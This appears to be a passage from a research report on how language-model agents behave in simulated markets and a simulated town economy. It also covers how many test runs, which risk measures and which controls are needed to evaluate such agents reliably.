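| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 0% | 76 | 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 |

Five models produced bubbles, and three stayed at or very near 60. The other seven had no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles need a model of middling ability, which can project a trend but doesn't settle on the fundamental value. When they switched off only Qwen3-14B's reasoning phase, its bubbles disappeared. Reasoning may lower costs in the Beer Game, but it made Qwen3-14B's prices less stable in this market.

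Some models may have memorized the 2008 experiment from their training data. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could both identify it when asked, which might help explain their calm prices. But o3 could identify it too, and its markets always had a bubble.

### Calm agents that join a bubble

Saxena and colleagues also put six different models into one market. In single-model markets, two of these models always produced bubbles and four never did. The mixed market had a bubble in 26 of 50 runs, although only the random seed changed between runs. Six runs stayed fairly calm for 25 periods before a bubble formed, so a test half as long would have missed those bubbles.

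GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash must have raised their forecasts too. Saxena and colleagues calculate that the price could not have passed about 655 if these two models had kept forecasting 60, and it went well above that. Raising their forecasts was sensible, since forecasting 60 earns nothing when everyone else forecasts much more.

The researchers placed either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 mini among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both models' forecasts started at 60 and then began to follow the trend. Gemini 3 Flash earned an average of 536 points a period, and GPT-5 mini earned 320. Gemini's written reasons included guesses about what the other agents would forecast.

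The market with the better forecaster was also more volatile. After a bubble's peak, the price halved in 5.9 periods on average with Gemini 3 Flash, 8.6 with Qwen3-14B in all six positions, and 9.2 with GPT-5 mini. A firm that looked only at its own agent's earnings would choose Gemini 3 Flash and overlook its effect on everyone else.

Every market with five Qwen3-14B agents had a bubble, so mixing models does not always make the outcome unpredictable. The even split between bubbles and calm came from a single line-up of agents.

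### A market with a known final value

Agents stayed much closer to the fundamental value in an earlier experiment with actual trading. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave each trader 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 periods, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14, the average dividend of 0.7 divided by the interest rate. All the traders knew this. Each period, they submitted orders, and a program chose the price at which the most shares would change hands.

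In the human sample, 342 people traded in 19 markets. They came from Caltech and an online recruitment service, and could earn a bonus for good trading. Their shares sold for an average of 31, more than twice what they were worth.

Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market. The table shows how far prices typically were from 14, measured by root mean squared error. The human figure uses the average price across all the human markets.

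| Traders | Typical price error |
|---|---|
| People | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't infer from these errors how current models would trade. Some kinds of error were also rare or absent in the human markets. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's traders let the price fall well below 14, even though anyone could have bought shares and waited for the buyback.

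Henning and colleagues then ran three markets that each mixed all six models, with four traders per model. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third had a bubble that peaked lower than the average human one. Three markets are too few to estimate how often mixed markets produce bubbles.

The traders' average earnings could not have revealed that bubble. Trading moves cash between traders but creates none, so a bubble changes who gets the money but not the average, which is about 674 units apart from luck with dividends. In the mixed markets, each model's average was between 669 and 690.

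### Agents that ignore the crowd

Markets can also become unstable when traders copy each other. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested this at the US Federal Reserve by repeating a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino. The human players in the original were 32 finance professionals in London, in four groups of eight.

An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader sees all earlier trades and gets a private signal about the value that is right 70% of the time. Each period, every trader states what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one, and a computer picks one trader to trade. A program acting as market maker then adjusts the price. Traders herd when they follow the majority of earlier trades regardless of their private signal.

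In one version, everyone knows there is news about the asset, so following the signal is always best. In the other, news occurs only 15% of the time. Traders who receive a signal know there is news, but the market maker doesn't. It therefore adjusts the price more cautiously, which can make herding profitable.

| Share of decisions | People, news certain | Agents, news certain | People, news uncertain | Agents, news uncertain |
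|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed either signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Herded | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Traded against the majority | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Refused to trade on either signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |

(Hansen and Lee had to estimate how people's crowd-related trades divided between herding and trading against the majority.)

The agents' figures are averages across four models that Hansen and Lee ran separately, so they don't measure the effect of mixing models. The averages also hide large differences between the models. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed either signal 98% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro did so less often than people.

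The agents acted independently partly because they mistakenly ignored earlier trades. In one session with uncertain news, earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and passed once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset based on the signal alone, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one.

For a trader who knows there is news, each extra purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26. Three more purchases than sales make the odds 11.5 to 1. A bad signal reduces them to 4.9 to 1, so the asset's expected value is still 83. The market maker multiplies its odds by only 1.17 for each purchase, so the price was still 62. Buying was the right choice after either signal, but Claude would have sold after a bad one.

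Hansen and Lee then told the agents when herding would be profitable. The agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0. A bank that tunes its agents for profit would therefore have a strong reason to bring herding back. Small changes to the wording also affected their trading. When red stood for good news and green for bad, agents herded in 9% of decisions, more often than the professionals, and traded against both signals in another 25%.

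### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments differ in what traders know and what earns them money.

| | Saxena and colleagues | Henning and colleagues | Hansen and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Dividend and interest rate | Final value of 14 | Private signal, right 70% of the time |
| What pays | Forecasting the price that all the forecasts create | Dividends, interest and trading profits | Trading in the direction of the true value |
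| Agents' results | From no bubbles to a bubble every time | Prices much closer to the true value than people's | No herding until told that it pays |

Feedback probably explains much of the disagreement. In Hansen and Lee's market, the asset's value is set at random before trading starts, so an agent can ignore the crowd and still profit. In Saxena and colleagues' market, the crowd's forecasts set the price that players must predict, so a player who ignores the crowd loses points. Henning and colleagues' traders could profit by reselling at a higher price, but the known buyback gave them a reason not to pay much more than 14.

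The choice of model also matters. In the same market, the asset price peaked above 900 with o3-mini but stayed at 60 with Gemini 3 Flash. Saxena and colleagues tested none of the models used in the other two experiments, so we can't say how much each factor contributes. Running the same few models in all three markets would help to separate the factors.

Agents can also move together even when their herding rate is low. Hansen and Lee's agents acted on independent private signals, but if a thousand agents read the same news report and each relies on its own reading, they may all buy at once. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) presents a conceptual model of this risk, in which similar agents respond alike and varied ones may improve pricing. But Saxena and colleagues found that a market of identical Gemini agents was perfectly calm and a varied one was unpredictable.

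Prompts can make simulated markets more or less stable. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that agents' individual biases added up to market bubbles, and that prompts written to suppress those biases made the bubbles significantly smaller. For financial stability, agents' behaviour in a crisis matters more than their average behaviour. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes the idea that agents move together more under stress as still untested.

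### A town where money stops moving

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) follows money through a simulated version of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The simulation has 762 businesses and 100 agents. The agents work shifts and buy things, and some own a business. The program tracks every rupee. Of 98 runs, 91 passed the researchers' checks. Most lasted two simulated weeks, four lasted 12 weeks and one lasted 26.

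In nine of the runs, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees after the first day. About 13 simulated days later, they still held 96.7% of the money. (Regmi and colleagues also report a jump in the wealth gap about twice the size of the grant, so one of those figures must be wrong.) Spending records give a similar result. After the grant, recipients spent 2,096 rupees each and the other agents spent 1,896, a difference of 4% of the grant, which could be due to chance.

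Regmi and colleagues compare this with real households, which typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. But studies of real windfalls usually cover months, so people might also have most of the money left after 13 days.

The researchers also varied the number of tourists. They call the result a demand shock, but the figures compare separate runs that had few or many tourists throughout.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
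|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists arriving per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | |

Revenue rose entirely because more businesses made sales and each sold more (1.50 × 3.07 is about 4.6). Wages and menu prices hardly changed, and the small differences could be chance. Wages equalled 90% of revenue with few tourists but 20% with many. Agents' economic actions succeeded about 96% of the time, so tests of individual agents would have given little indication that the extra revenue would stay with businesses instead of raising wages.

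### The agents' choices or the town's rules?

Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the agents' reluctance to change prices from the effect of the menus, which they had designed to be sticky. Their description gives several reasons to suspect that the simulation's rules contributed to the sticky prices.

There are far more businesses than agents, so unless some agents own many businesses, most businesses have no owner who could change their prices. Even owners rarely set prices. In a typical run, only about 18 of the agents' roughly 28,000 actions were calls to the price-setting tool.

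Higher revenue has no built-in effect on wages either. When many tourists visited, 458 businesses made sales, although the town has only 100 possible workers. Many businesses could apparently sell more without using more labor. In a real town, a busy restaurant would need more staff, and its owner might have to raise pay to find them.

Saving the grant may also have been a reasonable choice. The median agent in the ordinary runs finished with about 24,000 rupees, more than ten times what agents without a grant spent in 13 days. Food is the only kind of purchase among the actions that Regmi and colleagues name, and an agent that can already afford all its meals has little reason to buy more food when it receives another 5,000 rupees.

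The agents' choices affected the economy in other ways. When Regmi and colleagues replaced the Qwen model with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and kept the town the same, median wealth fell by 23% and the number of agents who moved between fifths of the wealth ranking rose by 62%. Each result had a p-value of 0.0039, the lowest possible with nine matched pairs of runs, because all nine pairs changed in the same direction.

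This does not show why the money stalled. The gpt-oss agents never received the cash grant, so we don't know whether they would have spent it. The failure rate of economic actions also more than doubled with the new model, so some of the lost wealth may reflect trouble with the tools rather than different economic decisions.

Deleting the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy. Median wealth fell by 4%, which could easily be chance. With only six pairs of runs, the result could be significant at the 5% level only if all six changed in the same direction, so the test could have missed a moderate effect, especially in two-week runs.

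With the Qwen model, about 97% of invitations to talk failed, mainly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could join. The agents also contributed to the failures, showing no measurable shift away from the invitation tool despite receiving thousands of error messages explaining the problem.

Replacing the language-model agents with simple programs would be a good way to test whether the town's rules make money stall. Each program could spend a third of any windfall and raise wages whenever its business was busy. If money still stalled, the rules would be responsible, but if it circulated, the agents' choices would be the more likely cause of the original stall. Regmi and colleagues suggest a milder test, reminding owners that they can raise wages, but have not run it.

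### No human town, and wealth that still moved

No one has run the same town with human players, so the simulation cannot show whether agents manage an economy better or worse than people would. Human players might also keep menu prices the same if changing them took effort and brought little reward.

Surveys offer an indirect comparison between language models and people. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked language models how households would change their spending if their earnings unexpectedly rose or fell by 10%. Most of the models gave a narrower range of answers than the 1,000 US households used for comparison. A simulated town whose agents all run on one model may therefore lack the free spenders who help keep money moving in a real town.

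The town's wealth rankings changed slowly. Regmi and colleagues compared agents' wealth ranks at the start and end of a run using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the final order is unrelated to the first.

| Length of run | Runs | Rank correlation | Agents who moved to another fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% |
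| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% |

If ranks were reshuffled at random, 80% of agents would move to another fifth of the ranking. The order seems almost fixed after two weeks, but correlations were lower in all four 12-week runs than in any two-week run. The 26-week figure comes from a single run, so it is much less certain. The simulation with the cash grant ran for only two weeks, so how much of the grant agents would have spent by week 12 is unknown.

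## How many runs a test needs and which costs it should count

Regmi and colleagues ran their 26-week town simulation only once. A single run shows that an outcome can happen, but not how often it does. Long and colleagues played each set-up 30 times, enough for a rough average but too few to find rare disasters.

### Failures that 30 runs can miss

Suppose agents lose control of their costs in 2% of runs. The chance that this never happens in a test of 30 runs is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the test would miss the problem more often than not.

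A clean record therefore proves less than it seems to. After n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 runs this is 9.5%, or almost one run in ten.

| True failure rate | Chance that 30 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 2% | 55% | 149 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 |
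| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 |

If a firm used agents with a 2% failure rate in 100 separate supply chains, the chance of at least one failure would be 87%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites a similar forecast by researchers at Anthropic that behaviour too rare to stand out in tests may have serious effects once people use a model on a large scale.

To reach rare behaviour, researchers using that paper's method collect increasingly severe cases in stages, estimate how likely each stage is given the one before, and multiply the probabilities. Similarly, researchers could play 200 Beer Games up to week 12, save the 20 with the largest backlogs, and finish each one ten times. If 20 of the 200 endings were disasters, the estimated rate would be 10% of 10%, or 1%. They would expect only about two disasters in 200 ordinary games. The estimate would be too low if disasters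 often developed from games with small backlogs in week 12. It would also be less certain if most of the 20 disasters came from the same few saved games.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) aims instead to find as many hidden failures as possible with a fixed amount of computing. It uses a short first round of tests to decide which prompts to repeat. This helps developers fix problems, but a firm can't use the failure rate among the chosen prompts to judge how often the agent fails in ordinary use.

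### How precise the averages are

An average is much easier to estimate than a rare failure. For GPT-5 mini in the 25-week game, the mean cost was 3,927 and the standard deviation was 1,772. The mean of 30 such runs is typically off by 1,772/√30, or about 324. For 30 runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.05 times that far in each direction:

3,927 ± 660, or about 3,270 to 4,590

This interval describes the average over many runs, and a single run can easily fall outside it. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost 8,644.

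Llama 4 Maverick's average was 99 higher than GPT-5 mini's, but the difference between the two averages is typically off by about 500. The runs therefore can't tell a firm which model is cheaper. To plan a better test, researchers can use power analysis, which calculates how many runs they need to detect a difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two set-ups with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, each needs about

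$$n = \frac{7.85\,(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}{d^2}$$

runs. With these two models, a difference of 1,000 would take about 60 runs of each, and a difference of 500 would take about 240. Confirming a difference of 99 would take about 6,000, which is hardly worth the trouble.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recommend this kind of planning for all tests of agents. They gave coding agents the same 500 software problems ten times in each of 12 configurations. Within a configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who ran the test once and reported an improvement of two or three points might just have been lucky.

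Measures of spread are uncertain too. With 30 runs, a standard deviation is typically off by about 13% of its value, and by more if a few runs are very expensive. Long and colleagues report coefficients of variation of 12% with the budget cap and 13% with post-training, which are too close to rank. The drop from 26% without either is large enough to be convincing.

### The worst run and the worst 5%

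The cost of the worst run depends on how many runs there are, because an extra run can raise the maximum but never lower it. If GPT-5 mini's costs followed a bell curve, the worst of 10 runs would cost about 6,700 on average, the worst of 30 about 7,500, and the worst of 1,000 about 9,700, even though the agents would be equally reliable in all three tests. Researchers should therefore compare maximums only between tests with the same number of runs. Even then, they are comparing just one run from each test, as Long and colleagues do when they report a 45% reduction for the budget cap.

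A better measure is the average cost in the worst 5% of cases, called conditional value at risk (CVaR). With 100 runs, it is the average of the five most expensive. More runs make it more precise without steadily raising it. Long and colleagues cite research on CVaR but report maximums instead. Their 30 runs would have given a poor estimate of CVaR, because 5% of 30 is only one and a half runs.

CVaR can still hide a single ruinous case. The table shows two invented set-ups with 100 runs each.

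| | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 95 ordinary runs | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Cost of the other five | 3,000 each | 1,500 each for four, 9,000 for one |
| Average cost | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 3,000 | 3,000 |

A firm with reserves of 5,000 would survive every run of set-up A but not every run of set-up B, so it should also estimate how often costs exceed its reserves.

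Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about averages in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They propose twelve measures of reliability and combine most of them into one score, but leave harmful actions out of that score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could otherwise score well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as common for agents to have mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones.

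### Separating the sources of variation

Demand was identical in all 30 runs, so the interval for GPT-5 mini covers only the model's own inconsistency.

Long and colleagues also ran a game in which customers bought four cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, so the usual jump in demand can't be the only cause of the variation. The differences were slight at the retailer and larger upstream and in later weeks.

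In the coding tests, one agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it would solve 15.5% of the problems five times in a row, compared with only 0.5% if all the problems had been equally hard for it. The agent solved some problems reliably and others hardly ever, which its average score does not show. Agents in a supply chain may likewise handle some demand patterns well every time and others badly every time.

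*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes the intraclass correlation as a measure of this. If each demand path counts as a task, it is

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{paths}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{paths}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeats}}}$$

where the numerator is the variance between the true average costs of different paths, and the last term is the variance between repeats of one path. Suppose these are 120,000 and 40,000. The ICC is then 0.75, so demand accounts for three-quarters of the variance and the agents' inconsistency for one quarter. A high ICC does not prove that agents are consistent, since very varied demand would also raise it. Researchers should report the spread between repeats as well, which here has a standard deviation of 200.

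These figures also help divide a fixed number of runs. With 200 runs, playing 20 paths ten times each would give an overall average that is typically off by about 79, while playing 100 paths twice each would reduce that error to about 37. Playing one path 200 times would measure the agents' inconsistency very precisely but leave the effect of demand unknown.

Two further sources of variation are the model version and the wording of the prompt. A full test changes one factor at a time.

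| What changes | What stays the same | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Demand, model version, prompt | The model's own inconsistency |
| Demand path | Model version, prompt | Sensitivity to customers' behaviour |
| Model version | Demand, prompt | The effect of an update |
| Prompt wording | Demand, model version | Sensitivity to phrasing |

Researchers need to run each setup repeatedly, or they could mistake the model's ordinary inconsistency for the effect of a change. They also can't assume that a newer version will be more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

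For the last row, Rabanser and colleagues reword an agent's instructions without changing their meaning. They divide the agent's success rate with the new wording by its original rate and cap the result at 1. The cap makes this measure less suitable for the Beer Game because it hides improvements. GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44% when Long and colleagues reworded the goal, and a capped score would treat that as perfect stability. A firm should count large changes in either direction, since either shows that the result depends on wording.

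Testing one factor at a time can also miss combinations, such as a wording that helps one model and harms another.

### Controls for a fair comparison

To compare agents with people, researchers could prepare 20 demand paths, some with a lasting jump, some with a temporary one and some with none. The agents would play each path ten times. People would remember a path they had already played, so each human team would play several different paths, and several teams would play each path. Researchers would also run the steady-ordering rule on all 20.

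People and agents would receive the same figures each week. If the agents' prompts included customer purchases or a spending limit, people would see them on their screens too. Both groups should also get the same practice. Each human team could first play three unscored games, while the agents played the same three and kept their notes for later prompts. Reporting the first practice game separately would show how beginners compare with untrained agents.

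A placebo, meaning a change that should make no difference, helps check the test itself. Regmi and colleagues changed only the layout of their town. Two of the eight outcomes in their results table changed clearly, although they describe the effects as null. Agents used tools 9% more often, and the failure rate of their economic actions fell by 15.5%. Both results had a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairs of runs. Either the layout matters or chance can produce such results, so other effects of similar size in this town warrant some caution.

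Technical limits can also influence results. In CEO Arena, Yan and colleagues limited the replies, tokens and time each agent could use for a weekly decision. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to submit a valid decision in 24% of its weeks in the main runs, compared with less than 1% for GPT-6 Astra. When this happened, the company kept its old settings. Some of Claude Sonnet 5's losses may therefore come from unfinished decisions rather than bad ones.

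In the repeated runs, Claude Sonnet 5 failed to submit a decision in only 9% of weeks. Its average loss with the repeated seed was $318,000 in the main runs, but $176,000 and $195,000 in the two repeats. Before the repeats, Yan and colleagues changed how the system recovered from unfinished decisions and removed a token limit for two other models, so differences between the main runs and the repeats may not come entirely from the agents' own inconsistency.

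### What each decision costs

The costs in the Beer Game include only stock and backorders, not the computing that agents use or the time people spend making or checking decisions. Published token counts are available for three of the simulations and give some idea of how much computing the agents used.

| Simulation | Total tokens | Divided by | Tokens for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| happily.ai's Beer Game | 13.6 million | 592 orders | 23,000 |
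| Town economy | 21.5 billion | 2.44 million decisions | 8,800 |
| CEO Arena | 8.25 billion | 424 companies | 19.5 million |

The CEO Arena average understates token use by agent-run companies because 48 of the 424 companies followed fixed rules or took no action, and so used no tokens. Without them, the average is about 22 million tokens, or roughly 370,000 for each weekly decision with complete records. Usage ranged from about 186,000 tokens per recorded decision for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 518,000 for Qwen 3.8 Max.

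Token counts alone do not determine the bill, because providers usually charge less for input they have already processed and stored, and more for output. About 92% of the tokens in CEO Arena were input, including stored text. Yan and colleagues also left out failed attempts, which a provider may still charge for.

Computing costs matter to researchers too. Regmi and colleagues planned 30 runs for each condition, with a rule allowing them to cut this to 15 if runs cost too much. They ended up with nine after moving the model to their own servers and making the runs longer.

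For a firm, other costs may be much larger. Suppose agents manage a four-stage supply chain for 25 weeks, placing 100 orders, and use as many tokens per order as in happily.ai's test. The remaining figures are invented. Tokens cost an average of $2 per million, a planner who costs $60 an hour spends three minutes checking each order, and 2% of runs end in a failure that costs $20,000.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
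|---|---|---|
| Model use | 100 × 23,000 tokens at $2 per million | $4.60 |
| Supervision | 100 × 3 minutes at $60 an hour | $300.00 |
| Failures | 2% × $20,000 | $400.00 |
| Total | | $704.60 |

Even if tokens cost ten times as much, model use would still be the smallest cost. Supervision is a larger cost and could cancel out the benefit of using agents. If the planner could have chosen each order in three minutes without an agent, the firm would save no working time.

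Better ordering is more likely to pay for supervision when a firm sells more. Post-training cut the Qwen agents' costs by 633 in the 25-week game, where customers buy only eight cases a week. If that were in dollars, $300 of supervision would use up almost half the savings. A firm that sold 100 times as much could save about 100 times as much on stock and backorders, but would still have the same 100 orders to check.

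The failure rate is the hardest part to estimate. After 30 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be 9.5%, which would raise the expected loss from $400 to $1,900.

If the firm checked only the largest 10% of orders, it would save $270 per run, which would pay off as long as the failure rate rose by less than 1.35 percentage points. But the firm would need about 2,200 runs under each policy to distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 3.35% with reasonable confidence. Those runs would cost about $21,000 in tokens and more than $700,000 in planners' time. The firm would do better to look for failures in stages, as in the earlier example, and to limit how much any one failure can cost.

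### Has the model seen the game before?

Researchers and teachers have written about the Beer Game for decades, so descriptions of it are probably in most models' training data. In the prompt they print, Long and colleagues tell the model that it is the retailer in the "Beer Distribution Game", and their main tests use the standard rise in demand from four cases to eight. A model that has learned this pattern could know, unlike a first-time player, that demand will rise once and then stay level.

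Prior exposure to the game could also make an agent play worse. Much of the writing about the game describes players who panic and order too much, and a model might imitate them instead of following the published advice. o3 recognised the asset-market experiment and still produced bubbles, so asking a model whether it recognises the game is not enough to tell how exposure affects its play.

A better test changes the game so that memorised answers no longer fit. Researchers could start by removing the game's name and replacing beer with, say, hospital supplies, much as Allen and McDonald disguised their battery company. Researchers could then change the rules one at a time.

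| Change to the game | A sensible response | A sign of memorised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers always buy four cases | Keep ordering about four | Orders rise around week 5 |
| Demand falls from eight to four | Reduce orders | Orders stay high |
| Holding a case costs 1.00 and a backorder 0.50 | Keep less stock | Stock stays at its usual level |
| Goods arrive after one week instead of three | Keep less on order | The usual amount stays on order |

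Inventory theory gives rough targets for the last two changes. When demand is uncertain, a stage should hold enough stock to meet it with a probability of

backorder cost / (backorder cost + holding cost)

This ratio is 1.00/1.50, or 67%, with the usual costs and 33% with the costs swapped. With the shorter delay, the retailer in the first section's worked example would need an inventory position of 24 cases instead of 40 once customers were buying eight cases a week.

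Long and colleagues may already have the data for the first change, because they ran games in which customers bought four cases every week. If the retailer's agent often raised its orders in week 5 of those games, it was probably expecting the famous jump in demand. If its orders stayed near four, that would be some evidence against memorisation, though it would not rule out other kinds of prior knowledge.

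An altered game may also be harder for any player, so higher costs alone would not prove that an agent had relied on memory. Researchers would need to test a fixed ordering rule and first-time human players in both versions. Suppose agents' costs are 1.5 times the rule's in the standard game and three times the rule's in the altered one, while beginners' costs are four times the rule's in both. The agents' advantage over beginners would be much smaller in the altered game, which would suggest that much of their advantage in the standard game came from familiarity with it.
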